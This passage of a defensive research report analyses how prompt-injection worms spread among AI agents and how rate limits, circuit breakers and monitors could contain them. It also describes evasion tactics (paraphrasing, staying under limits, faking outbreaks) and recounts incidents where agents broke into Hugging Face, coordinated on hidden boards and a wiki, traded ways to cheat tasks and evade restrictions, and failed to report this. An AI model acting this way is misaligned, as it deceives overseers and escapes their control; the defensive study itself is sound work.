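| 4 hours | 76 minutes | 17 hours | 7.6 hours |

OpenClaw's default heartbeat is 30 minutes, so the limits would be half those for an hourly cycle, assuming that an agent meets five others at each heartbeat.

Detection uses up part of the time. Suppose monitoring detects an outbreak only once 50 agents carry the worm. By then 2.7 of the 4.2 cycles have passed, which leaves 1.5 cycles to warn others and activate the filter. Each cycle of delay multiplies the infections by about four, so if the filter starts one cycle late, some 1,600 agents are already infected instead of 400.

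The result depends heavily on the assumed rates, as the next table shows. The first-attempt row uses the average across AgentWorm's five models when the worm gets only one try at each agent. The Claude Opus 4.6 row uses the model's LivePI score, which measures whether an injection works, not whether the agent passes it on, so the true time limits may be longer.

| Contacts per cycle and success rate | Isolate each agent within | Activate a shared filter within |
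|---|---|---|
| 5 contacts, 84% (Minimax-M2.5) | 0.24 cycles | 3.6 cycles |
| 5 contacts, 63% (average of five models) | 0.32 cycles | 4.2 cycles |
| 5 contacts, 46% (first attempts only) | 0.43 cycles | 5.0 cycles |
| 5 contacts, 40% (Kimi-K2.5) | 0.50 cycles | 5.5 cycles |
| 5 contacts, 10.7% (Claude Opus 4.6 in LivePI) | 1.9 cycles | 14 cycles |
| 1 contact, 63% | 1.6 cycles | 12 cycles |

The filter limits here assume slower spread, with newly infected agents starting to infect others in the next cycle. Cutting an agent's new contacts from five per cycle to one gives defenders about as much extra time as replacing an average model with a highly resistant one.

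### Where agents differ from machines in 2001

The same basic timing requirements apply to agent worms as to network worms. Isolation has to happen before the next infection, while a filter has to take effect faster than the whole outbreak grows. But agents differ in three ways from Code Red, which chose its targets at random, infected every vulnerable machine it reached and sent the same code each time.

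Repeated dealings with the same partners slow a worm, but a few agents may have far more contacts than average. An agent that writes to 50 others per hourly cycle would infect a new one about every two minutes, so the 19-minute limit would be too long for it. On a forum where each post reaches every member, Wang and Saxena calculate that even the most resistant model passes the threshold once there are more than ten agents. A single post could then spread the worm widely before anyone isolated its author. However, the calculation assumes that members respond to posts as they do to the attacks in LivePI, and the failed worms on Moltbook suggest that they usually respond less.

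Moore and colleagues point out that simply rescaling the growth rate can represent a worm that prefers certain targets. This works for the average outbreak, but it does not show how much an outbreak depends on which agent is infected first. Defenders who want a safe margin should therefore plan for a well-connected agent being infected early, much as the 2003 team planned for lucky probes.

Agents also refuse some messages, so a worm may have to try again. In AgentWorm's trials, attacks on DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 54% of the time at the first attempt and 78% within three attempts, whereas the success rate against GLM-5 rose only from 48% to 56%. Each retry takes time and leaves another suspicious message for a defender to find. Refusals protect a population less if all its agents run on similar models, because a worm tuned to one of them will work on most. Of the 15 designs for AI trading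 systems that Wang and Saxena examined, 12 relied on a single model family.

Paraphrasing is the difference that most weakens a shared filter. Moore and colleagues noted that filtering loses its advantage against a worm that keeps changing its form. In the extreme case, each infected machine needs its own signature, and filtering works no better than blacklisting. An agent that rewrites the worm's instructions at each hop changes the worm's form without any effort by the attacker. For agents, the extreme case would cut the time available to react from about four cycles to a third of a cycle.

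Most real filters would fall between these extremes. If a filter catches 90% of the worm's transmissions, each infected agent still infects an average of 0.315 others per cycle. The number of infections then doubles every 2.5 cycles instead of every half cycle, so the outbreak grows about five times more slowly but doesn't stop.

Some agent worms have a fixed part that a filter can target however the worm's text is worded, such as the links and packages in AgentWorm or the attacker's web service in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. Blocking that service would force the assistants to copy the instructions from memory, and they lose some of the content each time. An attacker could prepare several links or services in advance, but defenders would still have only a short list to block, rather than every possible rewording.

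Containment in 2003 was meant to hold back a network worm until machines received a software patch that made them immune. Wang and Saxena note that agents have no complete fix, because attackers who adapt their text can get past the published defences. Cleaned agents can be reinfected, so a filter may have to stay in place for much longer than a day.

### How long people take

Moore and colleagues judged each defence after 24 hours because they thought motivated specialists would need at least a day to develop and distribute a remedy. During the Code Red outbreak, it took sixteen days to fix most of the vulnerable machines, and thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks. A block prepared beforehand can take far less time to activate than a repair takes to develop and install.

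Much of the reaction time can pass before anyone decides to act, as an incident in July 2026 shows. Agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they exchanged messages through a server that supplied them with software packages. Because the agents did not join in because of a self-copying instruction, the incident is weak evidence about how worms spread, but better evidence about how quickly people notice and close a channel that agents should not have.

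According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message on the server on 12 May. A team at the company saw such messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a server outage in early July did not know that a message board existed. Engineers rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, and on 8 July agents set up a new one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that more than 50 agents joined it within a few hours and about 1,200 by the end of 13 July. Traffic peaked on 11 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that led to the board's closure on 19 July.

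People acted quickly once the alert came, and OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Blocking the second board took about a day at most, after eleven days to detect it. Passing on the warning took even longer, because what one team saw in May did not reach the people who could have acted on it in early July. Shutting down the models also took longer than closing the channel. OpenAI reported that the whole model family was shut down by 23 July, then found another copy still running and stopped it on 29 July.

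Hugging Face detected the break-in sooner, within days of the first code execution on its servers on 11 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says a language model that sorts security signals raised the alarm. Analysis agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company first had to switch models because commercial providers' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack code. It has since set up its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

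A responder who gets such an alert and only has to switch on a prepared filter could plausibly act within an hour. If detection was also quick, that would be fast enough for a worm with an hourly cycle, which leaves 1.9 to 4.2 hours to apply a shared filter. It would be far too slow for a one-minute cycle. People are even less suited to isolating agents one at a time, because they would have to meet the deadline for every new infection, around the clock. They are therefore too slow for fast worms and for any defence that relies on someone noticing the problem unaided, but they could be fast enough for some slower outbreaks.

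Automatic defences have met time limits of about this length in simulation. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) describes a defence that found and removed manipulated images of the kind used in Agent Smith within two to three rounds of chat, even when more agents carried such an image at the start. In the model by Gu and colleagues, an infected agent infects at most one other every two rounds on average, so this is close to the speed needed to contain the spread by cleaning agents one at a time. The defence worked on images, though, and an agent worm made of ordinary text would be harder to tell apart from legitimate messages. The tests also included agents based on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small and old model.

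## Rate limits and circuit breakers

Defences that only count messages can react within seconds because they don't have to process the meaning of each message. A rate limit caps how often an agent may send messages or contact others, so it slows every agent, healthy or infected. A circuit breaker does nothing until a measured quantity passes a threshold, then halts a whole channel or activity. A rate limit therefore disrupts normal work slightly but constantly, while a circuit breaker causes almost no disruption on a normal day and a great deal when it trips.

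"Circuit breakers" is also the name of a 2024 AI training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful output. That method changes the model and does not halt traffic between agents.

### The virus throttle

The best-known rate limit against worms comes from Matthew Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002). An infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy machine connects less often and mostly to machines it has contacted recently. Williamson therefore proposed limiting only connections to new machines.

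Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built the program and tested it on real worms. It controls what leaves a machine, so it protects everyone except the machine it runs on. It works in four steps:

1. The throttle keeps a list of the last five addresses that the machine contacted. Connections to these go through at once.
2. If the list is full, a request to connect to any other address joins a queue.
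3. Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the head of the queue and puts its address on the list in place of the oldest one.
4. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections.

The throttle queues excess requests instead of dropping them, so a healthy machine that briefly exceeds the limit suffers only a short delay. In normal use the queue rarely held more than a handful of requests, so a long queue is a warning sign. The fourth step, which was new in 2003, turns the throttle into a circuit breaker for a single machine.

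A worm that tries r new addresses per second adds about r − 1 requests to the queue each second, so the queue should fill in 100/(r − 1) seconds. For a test worm making 20 attempts per second, this gives 5.3 seconds, and the team measured 5.44. The worm made only five connections in that time. The throttle stopped Nimda, a 2001 worm that made 120 attempts per second, within a quarter of a second, after one connection. A version for the type of traffic Slammer used stopped that worm in 0.02 seconds, before anything got out.

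The team also released Nimda on a network of 16 machines. Without throttles, it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it. With throttles on three quarters, it reached about half of the machines in the same time and had not infected all of them after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it did not spread at all. Throttling seemed to cause honest users little disruption, since it flagged none of the recorded traffic from the company's own network as a worm, but the larger user trials had only begun.

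The throttle misses slow worms. By the formula for the queue, a worm that tries two new addresses per second takes 100 seconds to fill the queue, and a worm that tries one never fills it. One per second is 86,400 new addresses a day, far more than any agent needs to start an outbreak, so a throttle for agents would need a much lower limit. Email is a closer model for agents than web traffic, and Williamson later built a throttle for it, described in *Design, Implementation and Test of an Email Virus Throttle*. It relies on the same contrast, because an email virus writes to many different addresses much faster than a person does.

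### Slower growth is still growth

Moore and colleagues assessed the 2002 throttle design, which had no cap on the queue. They objected that even if every machine ran it, a worm would slow by a factor of ten at most and still grow exponentially. Such a throttle lowers the infection rate β, which lengthens the doubling time, but the worm still eventually reaches every machine.

The objection is correct as long as nobody cleans infected machines. If people or software clean them, a rate limit can push β below the cleaning rate γ, the threshold for growth. The rate limit and regular cleaning can then end an outbreak that would survive either one alone.

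*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) avoids the objection in another way, by limiting the total number of addresses a machine may contact over weeks or months, however quickly it contacts them. The outbreak is certain to die out if this limit is no larger than 1/p, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. For Code Red, 1/p was about 11,930, and few ordinary machines would ever need to contact that many new addresses. A limit of 10,000 would have given a 99% chance of keeping the total number of infected machines below 360.

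This approach is much harder to apply to agents because their p is higher. At AgentWorm's average success rate of 63%, 1/p is 1.6, so each agent could contact only one new agent in the whole period. At the 10.7% measured for Claude Opus 4.6, it could contact nine. Code Red needed thousands of attempts per victim, so it behaved very differently from an uninfected machine, but an agent worm needs only one or two conversations, which uninfected agents also have. An infected agent would also get a new allowance when the period ends, so someone has to check each agent before resetting its count.

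### Rate limits in the AgentWorm projection

The projection by Zhang and colleagues also shows how a limit on new contacts combines with cleaning. With k new contacts per cycle instead of five, a success rate p and a share g of infected agents cleaned, the plateau formula becomes

i* = 1 + ln(1 − g)/ln(1 + kp).

A result of zero or less means that the outbreak dies out. The table uses the average success rate of 63%.

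| New contacts per cycle | Infected at the plateau, 5% cleaned per cycle | Infected at the plateau, 50% cleaned per cycle | Cleaning per cycle needed to end the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 39% |
| 2 | 94% | 15% | 56% |
| 5 | 96% | 51% | 76% |

With one new contact per cycle and half of the infected agents cleaned, each cycle multiplies the infections by 1.63 × 0.5 = 0.82, and the outbreak shrinks. A second contact raises the factor to 1.13 and keeps about 15% of agents infected indefinitely. If operators clean only 5% per cycle, even the strictest limit leaves about 90% infected, but it slows the spread so that infections double every 1.6 cycles instead of every half cycle.

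Williamson's throttle lets repeated contacts pass freely, which helps a worm that tries again after a refusal. AgentWorm's average success rate was only 46% on the first attempt. If a platform also stopped agents from contacting a stranger again after a refusal, two new contacts per cycle would give a growth factor of (1 + 2 × 0.46) × 0.5 = 0.96, just low enough for the outbreak to die out. Limiting second attempts could therefore allow honest agents twice as many new contacts with about the same safety.

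### Where limits on sending fail

All these calculations assume that one message reaches one agent. On a public forum, a single post within every limit can reach thousands. The largest thread on Moltbook had 113,707 comments, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). The 0.49% of posts with at least 100 comments held about 62% of all comments. The same agent can comment many times, so these figures don't give the number of readers. If one permitted post reached 5,000 agents and infected one in a thousand, it would cause five infections. A useful limit for a forum would cap each post's audience, for example by showing a new post to only a few agents in its first hour.

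A worm can also stay below the limit. *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense* (Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues, 2004) simulated 1,000 machines in 100 local networks, where each network's gateway allowed a machine ten new outside contacts per time step. A worm that made exactly ten attempts per step spread as fast as it did with no defence. The limit hardly slowed a worm that aimed 90% of its attempts at its own local network, whatever its speed, because those attempts never passed through the gateway. If a company limits only the messages its agents send outside, a worm could likewise spread among the agents inside without hitting the limit.

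AgentWorm can spread without a burst of traffic. It writes a second rule into the startup file, which makes the agent add the worm's instructions to its ordinary replies in shared channels. An infected agent can therefore spread the worm while contacting only those it would have contacted anyway. Williamson's throttle depends on infected machines behaving differently from healthy ones, but here the text of the messages differs, not their number.

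Limits per agent do little to restrain an owner who runs many agents. A hundred agents, each limited to one post every half hour, can together publish 200 posts an hour. A limit per owner would close this gap, but the platform has to know which agents share an owner. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found that only 8 of 106,916 owner accounts linked to Moltbook had more than one agent. Perhaps few people run several agents there, or perhaps those who do register several owner accounts. The seven accounts that posted in near-perfect rhythm during Moltbook's clearest attempted outbreak suggest that at least some people register several.

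A strict limit on new contacts can also block honest agents that have many contacts. Almost every contact is new for a help desk or booking agent, so a limit of one new contact per cycle would stop its work. Bluesky, a social network for people, says it took its most active users into account when it set one of its limits. A limit high enough for the busiest honest users also gives every infected account the same allowance. The alternative is to exempt known busy agents. Attackers would most like to infect those agents, so the exemption would have to come with stricter checks on what they read and send.

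### What Moltbook enforced in 2026

Moltbook, a large public platform, uses such limits. An unofficial copy of its instructions, published by Implexa, lists a limit of one post every half hour for established agents and one every two hours for new ones. It also lists limits of one comment every 20 seconds, 50 comments a day, and 60 read requests and 30 write requests per minute. Other sources give different figures. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports a general limit of about 100 requests per minute, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a limit of 100 comments a day in an archived version from 31 January.

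Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after each change to Moltbook's rules. The January limit on comments had no visible effect, although a rush of new agents soon afterwards may have hidden one. On 8 February, Moltbook limited agents in their first 24 hours to three posts, 20 comments and one new community. The average number of first-day actions then fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0.

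That result is weaker evidence for containment than it looks. Almost all of the fall was in comments, while posts per new agent fell only from 3.78 to 3.57. That average is still above the limit of three, which suggests that the platform did not fully enforce it. Comments across the site had also fallen from a peak of 2.2 million a day between 4 and 6 February to below 10,000 a day by 11 to 12 February, so new agents would probably have commented less even without the rule.

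The limits also did not hold down total traffic. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) reports 371,085 posts on 9 February, the day after the new restrictions. About 7,700 agents could produce that many while keeping to the limit of one post per half hour. In the data collected by Zerhoudi and colleagues, the busiest day came slightly later and had only 148,897 posts, so the exact peak is uncertain.

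Moltbook's strongest control was the schedule that agents fetched from its server. On 5 February, Moltbook cut the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes, which gave each agent up to eight times as many chances to read and post. Around 1 March, it redesigned the schedule and told agents not to post merely because time had passed. Daily posts then fell by 48%, although the data cover only four days after the change. A platform can evidently slow healthy agents by editing one file. An infected agent may follow the worm's instructions instead, so a limit works on it only if the platform's servers reject excess messages.

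### How a circuit breaker works

Software engineers borrowed the circuit breaker from electrical wiring, where current flows only through a closed circuit. It has three states:

- Closed: messages flow normally while the breaker counts something, such as new contacts per minute.
- Open: the count has passed the threshold, and the breaker blocks the channel.
- Half-open: after a waiting period, the breaker lets a few messages through as a test. If the count stays normal, it closes again, and if not, it returns to open.

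The trigger should be something a program can count without a language model. Candidates include the length of the throttle's queues, the number of agents that edit their startup files within an hour, and the number that suddenly send the same link. With a lower threshold, the breaker trips sooner but causes more false alarms.

A circuit breaker can cover one channel, all messages between strangers, or an entire platform. A breaker for a single agent amounts to quarantine. A wider scope leaves the worm fewer ways around the block but also stops more legitimate work. Briesemeister and Porras, in *Formally Specifying Design Goals of Worm Defense Strategies*, show why the design goal has to account for this disruption. If the goal is only that every infected machine ends up isolated, a defence can meet it by cutting off everyone at the first alarm, or by waiting until every machine is infected.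 They therefore also require that at least one machine stay both uninfected and connected.

Someone or something also has to reset the breaker. Briesemeister and Porras warn that a defence that resets itself can switch on and off repeatedly until the worm has infected everyone. Based on the AgentWorm figures, with five contacts per cycle and half of the infected agents cleaned, infections roughly double in each cycle with the breaker closed and halve in each cycle with it open, so the breaker would have to stay open for two cycles after every closed one to make the outbreak shrink. With 5% cleaned, it would have to stay open for 27 cycles.

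The half-open test is also less reliable for infected agents than for ordinary software faults. A worm in a startup file survives the pause, and a small test may miss it. If 1% of agents are still infected and the breaker lets ten random agents send messages, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is infected. A test would need about 300 agents to have a 95% chance of including at least one infected agent. It is safer to have a person reset the breaker after someone has checked the startup files, but each false alarm then takes more work to clear.

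### How far an outbreak overshoots the threshold

After the number of infected agents passes the circuit breaker's threshold, infections keep multiplying until the block takes effect. At AgentWorm's 4.15-fold growth per cycle, if the breaker trips at n infected agents and the block takes effect d cycles later, n × 4.15^d agents will be infected by then.

| Delay after 20 agents are infected | Infected agents with five new contacts per cycle | Infected agents with one new contact per cycle |
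|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| One cycle | 83 | 33 |
| Two cycles | 344 | 53 |

At five contacts per cycle, 20 infections grow to about 470 in one cycle if newly infected agents can infect others immediately rather than from the next cycle. The breaker can also miss infections. If it detects only one in four, 80 agents are infected by the time its count reaches 20. A one-cycle delay then raises the total to 332, even if newly infected agents don't infect others until the next cycle.

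As the last column shows, the two measures work well together because a rate limit keeps the overshoot small and the breaker stops the growth that the limit only slows. Porras and colleagues tested a similar combination, in which gateways warned each other and blocked the worm after receiving enough warnings. Against the fastest randomly spreading worm, warnings alone stopped the outbreak only after about 80% of machines were infected, and rate limits alone merely delayed it. The combination kept the worm from gaining a significant foothold.

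Against a medium-speed worm, however, warnings alone did slightly better than warnings combined with a rate limit, because the limit held back some of the infection attempts that would have set off warnings. A breaker should therefore count all the messages agents try to send, including those the rate limit holds back.

### What stock markets have learned from trading halts

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since the crash of 1987, so markets offer the longest record of how they work in practice. During the flash crash of May 2010, an automatic rule paused trading in the main US stock-index future for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and the price began to recover, according to the joint report by the two US market regulators. This is only one case, but it shows that even a very short automatic pause can interrupt a feedback loop.

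China had the opposite experience in January 2016. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, judging that its harm outweighed its benefit. A common explanation is that traders rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. A worm's author who knew a breaker's threshold could similarly have infected agents send everything at once before it trips.

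A halt can also miss the event it is meant to stop. Wang and Saxena built a simulated market in which all three language models they tested sold their whole position after one fake headline. With 400 such agents, the market crashed in every run. The pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs. Each agent sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. The order freeze and hard loss limits that worked against the 2010-sized shock also prevented this crash. But none of the 15 trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a halt that works without the model, and none of the seven with public code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model.

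Market halts are an imperfect guide to containing agent worms, because prices can recover during a pause, whereas a worm stays in the agents' files. But markets do show how easily someone can produce the signal that trips a breaker. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. On an agent platform, an attacker with 20 accounts could imitate an outbreak and cause a breaker to shut down a channel that thousands of agents depend on, without infecting any of them.

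Requiring several warnings before a block, as Porras and colleagues did, protects against a single false report but not against an owner with many accounts. Limiting what the breaker blocks makes such an attack less rewarding. If it stops only messages between agents with no prior contact, a false outbreak delays new contacts while agents that already work together continue. However, a real worm can then keep spreading among them until someone cleans their files.

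## Detecting an outbreak by monitoring

A worm that spreads inside ordinary replies causes no burst of traffic, so a defence that only counts messages can miss it. Finding such a worm requires a monitor, a program or person that examines what agents write and do. Any defence that targets infected agents or the worm's text cannot start until a monitor raises an alarm.

### What a monitor can look for

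The simplest monitor compares each message with a list of known malicious texts, links and packages. This takes a fraction of a second and rarely flags a harmless message. But someone has to identify a worm before it can go on the list, so this kind of monitor cannot discover a new outbreak. It is more useful afterwards, for finding the remaining copies.

Another kind of monitor watches each agent for odd behaviour, such as suddenly writing to many strangers or editing a startup file just after reading a stranger's message. This requires no sample of the worm, but the monitor must watch the right files. Zha and Wang searched the code of their three agent programs and found 31 stores that an agent can rewrite and whose contents later return to its prompt. Five feed the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions. The other 26 feed the user prompt, which normally carries requests,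 and the models followed injected text more often there. A monitor that watched only the files for an agent's identity and rules would therefore miss most of the places where a worm can persist, including the more effective ones.

Evidence that something is spreading has to come from several agents, with the same text, link or behaviour appearing in one after another. Odd behaviour by one agent isn't enough, because the agent may have a good reason to change its files, or an ordinary prompt injection may have compromised it alone.

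Network security has used this signal for two decades. In *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (2004), Singh, Estan and colleagues described EarlyBird, a system that looked for strings of bytes that recurred in traffic between many senders and recipients. It needed no prior knowledge of a worm and detected several new ones before anyone had published a way to recognise them. Its false alarms came largely from spam and file-sharing, which also send the same content to many machines.

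Thousands of agents may also change the same file on the same day for an innocent reason, such as a software update. The order of events helps to distinguish an update from an outbreak. In an outbreak, agents show the pattern after contact with an agent that already had it, while an update affects agents regardless of contact. A monitor therefore has to record who wrote to whom as well as what they wrote.

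### Who can see the same thing in many agents

| Observer | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of an agent | That agent's files, messages and tool use | Agents that belong to other people |
| Messaging platform | Messages among all its members | Agents' files, and messages sent elsewhere |
| Model provider | Prompts and outputs of every agent that uses its models | Agents on other providers' models or on local ones |
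| Website operator | What agents post on the site | Who runs the agents and what else they do |

The model provider is best placed to monitor startup files, because their contents pass through its servers in every session. If the same new paragraph appeared in the prompts of hundreds of unrelated customers, the provider could in principle notice within one heartbeat. But it would have to compare different customers' private data, which some business contracts forbid it to keep.

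AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that defenders should not depend on healthy agents to report a worm, even though these agents read its messages first. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that, of roughly 1,200 agents, only a handful considered telling OpenAI about the unauthorised coordination and none did. Those agents were taking part in the activity, so they are a harsh test of whether healthy agents would report it. Some models do warn the agents they talk to, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, but such a warning reaches defenders only if agents have a channel for reporting to people.

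### Copying against paraphrase

A worm's author faces a trade-off between keeping it infectious and hiding it. Exact copies keep their full effect over many hops, but once defenders have one copy, they can match all the others. If each agent rewrites the text, exact matching fails, but the instructions tend to lose detail.

The success rates per hop that Zhang and colleagues measured for AgentWorm give a rough estimate of how much less reliably a worm spreads when a model has to rewrite it. At those rates, a single chain would survive ten hops 66% of the time through packages, which spread unchanged, but only 5% of the time through chat messages, which a model rewrites.

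An outbreak has many chains, however, so it can keep growing even if most of them die out. With five new contacts per cycle and the average success rates of the AgentWorm trials, infections would double every 0.43 cycles through packages and every 0.52 cycles through chat. By this measure, a worm that doesn't copy itself exactly spreads only about a fifth more slowly.

Rewriting helps defenders much more if the damage to the message accumulates. Suppose the transmission probability starts at 55%, the average for chat messages, and falls by a quarter with each hop. If every infected agent meets five others in all, the outbreak dies out after about 50 infections. If each meets ten, it dies out after about 1,800. Accumulated damage can therefore end an outbreak without a monitor, but the number of agents infected by then depends heavily on how many others each one meets.

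Attackers can also try to write text that keeps more of its effect when agents summarise it. Zha and Wang used language models to generate candidate texts, simulate the agents' summaries, and judge how much of the effect remained. They withheld the detailed measurements, so outsiders can't yet tell how far this shifts the trade-off. One quality they scored was whether necessary names and identifiers came through unchanged, and a monitor can search for those. A monitor can also compare messages by meaning instead of wording, using another model to turn each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. A looser comparison catches more paraphrases but also flags more honest messages.

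In *Thought Virus*, a three-digit number shifted the favourite animal of agents in a chain. Weckbecker and colleagues discarded the conversations that named the animal, which were fewer than 1% of the total. A filter that searches messages for harmful content would have found nothing in the rest. Some numbers also made agents further along the chain answer questions about common misconceptions less truthfully.

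The influence fades with each hop. It also relies on a link between a number and an animal that is specific to one model, so it would probably not spread to agents built on a different model. The tests used two small, old models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first agent was also instructed to spread its love of the number, so the number may well have recurred from message to message. A monitor that checks for unusual repetition, whether or not the repeated text seems harmful, might have detected it.

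### What published detectors achieve

Weckbecker and colleagues name three 2025 works as examples of automatic monitoring or filtering of messages between agents. All three were built to detect prompt injection, not to recognise spread.

LlamaFirewall, by Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta, combines two monitors. A small classifier called PromptGuard 2 scans incoming text for attacks in less than a tenth of a second. A larger language model checks whether the agent's reasoning and actions still serve the user's request. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks with hidden injections, the two monitors together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to about 1.8%, but the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed also fell, from 48% to 43%.

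PromptShield, by Jacob and colleagues, is a language model trained to separate injections from ordinary text and designed to keep false alarms rare enough for practical use. The third system, Attention Tracker by Hung and colleagues, checks whether a model's attention shifts from its original instructions to the injected ones. It needs no extra model call, but the attention values are available only to someone who runs the model.

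Alongside their email worm Morris II, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Virtual Donkey, a detector specifically for worms. It compares an assistant's input with its output, because a worm that copies itself makes the two unusually similar. In their tests it caught every worm, including some with previously unseen wording. A worm that changes its wording at each hop should be harder to catch, because the method depends on copying.

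| Detector | Share of attacks detected | Share of harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptShield | About 65% | 0.1% |
| LlamaFirewall's reasoning monitor, in Meta's own test | Over 80% | Under 4% |
| Virtual Donkey | 100% | 1.5% |

The figures come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. PromptShield's detection rate rises to about 95% if its users accept false alarms on 1% of harmless text, and the other systems could be adjusted similarly.

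G-Safeguard, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), comes closer to looking for spread. It treats a team of agents as a network linked by their messages, and trains a second model to identify compromised agents from the pattern of messages across the whole network. It then cuts the compromised agents' links. The researchers report that this restored over 40% of performance under prompt injection. That figure reflects both detection and the response, so it doesn't show how many compromised agents the system found.

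Published tests provide little evidence about how long detection takes. The defence in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* found manipulated images within two to three rounds of chat, but the figures above describe single messages, single sessions or small teams. None gives the time between the first infection on a busy network and the first alarm that a person or a circuit breaker would act on.

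### False alarms, and why matches help

Suppose a platform carries a million messages a day and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, which is PromptShield's rate in the table. The monitor would raise 1,000 false alarms a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take 83 hours, or a full working day for ten people. If a new worm has sent 20 messages and the monitor catches 65% of them, 13 of that day's 1,013 alarms are real. A circuit breaker that tripped at every alarm would keep the platform shut down almost constantly. Virtual Donkey's rate of 1.5% would produce 15,000 false alarms from the same traffic.

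The monitor raises far fewer false alarms if it waits until flagged messages from several agents match. If each day's 1,000 falsely flagged messages come from different agents and fall at random into 10,000 equally common kinds, the expected number of groups of k messages that match by chance is the number of possible groups of k, divided by 10,000^(k−1).

| Matching agents required | Expected false alarms per day |
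|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.04, or one every 24 days |

In practice, false alarms will be less evenly spread than this. If a company sends its agents a notice saying "please forward this to your team", and the monitor mistakes it for an injection, hundreds of matching alarms will arrive at once. Defenders can keep a list of approved mass messages, as network engineers do for common traffic. They also have to count owners rather than accounts, or one person with four accounts could produce the required match.

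Waiting for matches delays the response. In the AgentWorm projection with average success rates, defenders have 4.2 cycles to activate a shared filter. If the monitor flags 65% of infected agents, it will have four matches after about six infections, which the worm reaches in 1.3 cycles. That leaves enough time to respond if the monitor can see every agent. The next table shows what happens if it can see only some of them.

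| Share of agents the monitor can see | Infected agents when it has four matches | Cycles since the first infection | Cycles left to activate a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 62 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 615 | 4.5 | None |

A company that runs 400 of the 40,000 agents would on average recognise the outbreak after the deadline, even with a good detector. If it required only two matches instead of four, it would still have them only after about 300 infections, with a fifth of a cycle left before the deadline. The share of agents monitored therefore matters more here than the detector's accuracy. Monitoring every agent would produce four matches after 2.1 cycles, even with a detector that catches only 20% of infections.

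These times also assume that the monitor checks messages as agents send them. The system that OpenAI described in March 2026 for monitoring its internal coding agents instead reviews an agent's actions and reasoning after the session ends, then passes suspicious cases to people, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. That suits finding misconduct by single agents, but it is too late to stop an agent infected by a worm from sending messages during the session. The review could still supply the sample for a shared filter. If sessions last a few minutes, waiting for a human reviewer is likely to account for most of the delay.

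### How long detection took in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 show how long unwanted activity by agents can go unnoticed or unreported outside a laboratory. In one, OpenAI's agents used a public wiki to help each other with test questions. In the other, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal. Neither was a worm, so the incidents are not evidence of how fast a worm spreads.

The wiki was DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) describes more than 15,000 edits by agents, which traded ways to cheat on their tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. The agents used 3,700 names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. The researchers who found the edits give most of the dates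 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The moderator's date comes from Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first edit |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents make their first successful edit | 0 |
| 2 June | The wiki's moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam | 9 |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits in the following week | 23 |
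| 21 June | Visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI first appear | 28 |
| 22 June | The edits stop almost completely | 29 |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the edits | About 95 |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish | 103 |

The moderator was the first to notice the edits and had little reason to suspect anything but spam. For years the wiki had received about two edits a year, and at the peak it received about 77 an hour, so even a simple edit counter would have triggered an alert. But the moderator could not have learned from a count who ran the agents or how to stop them. OpenAI could have worked out both from its own records if someone there had known to look.

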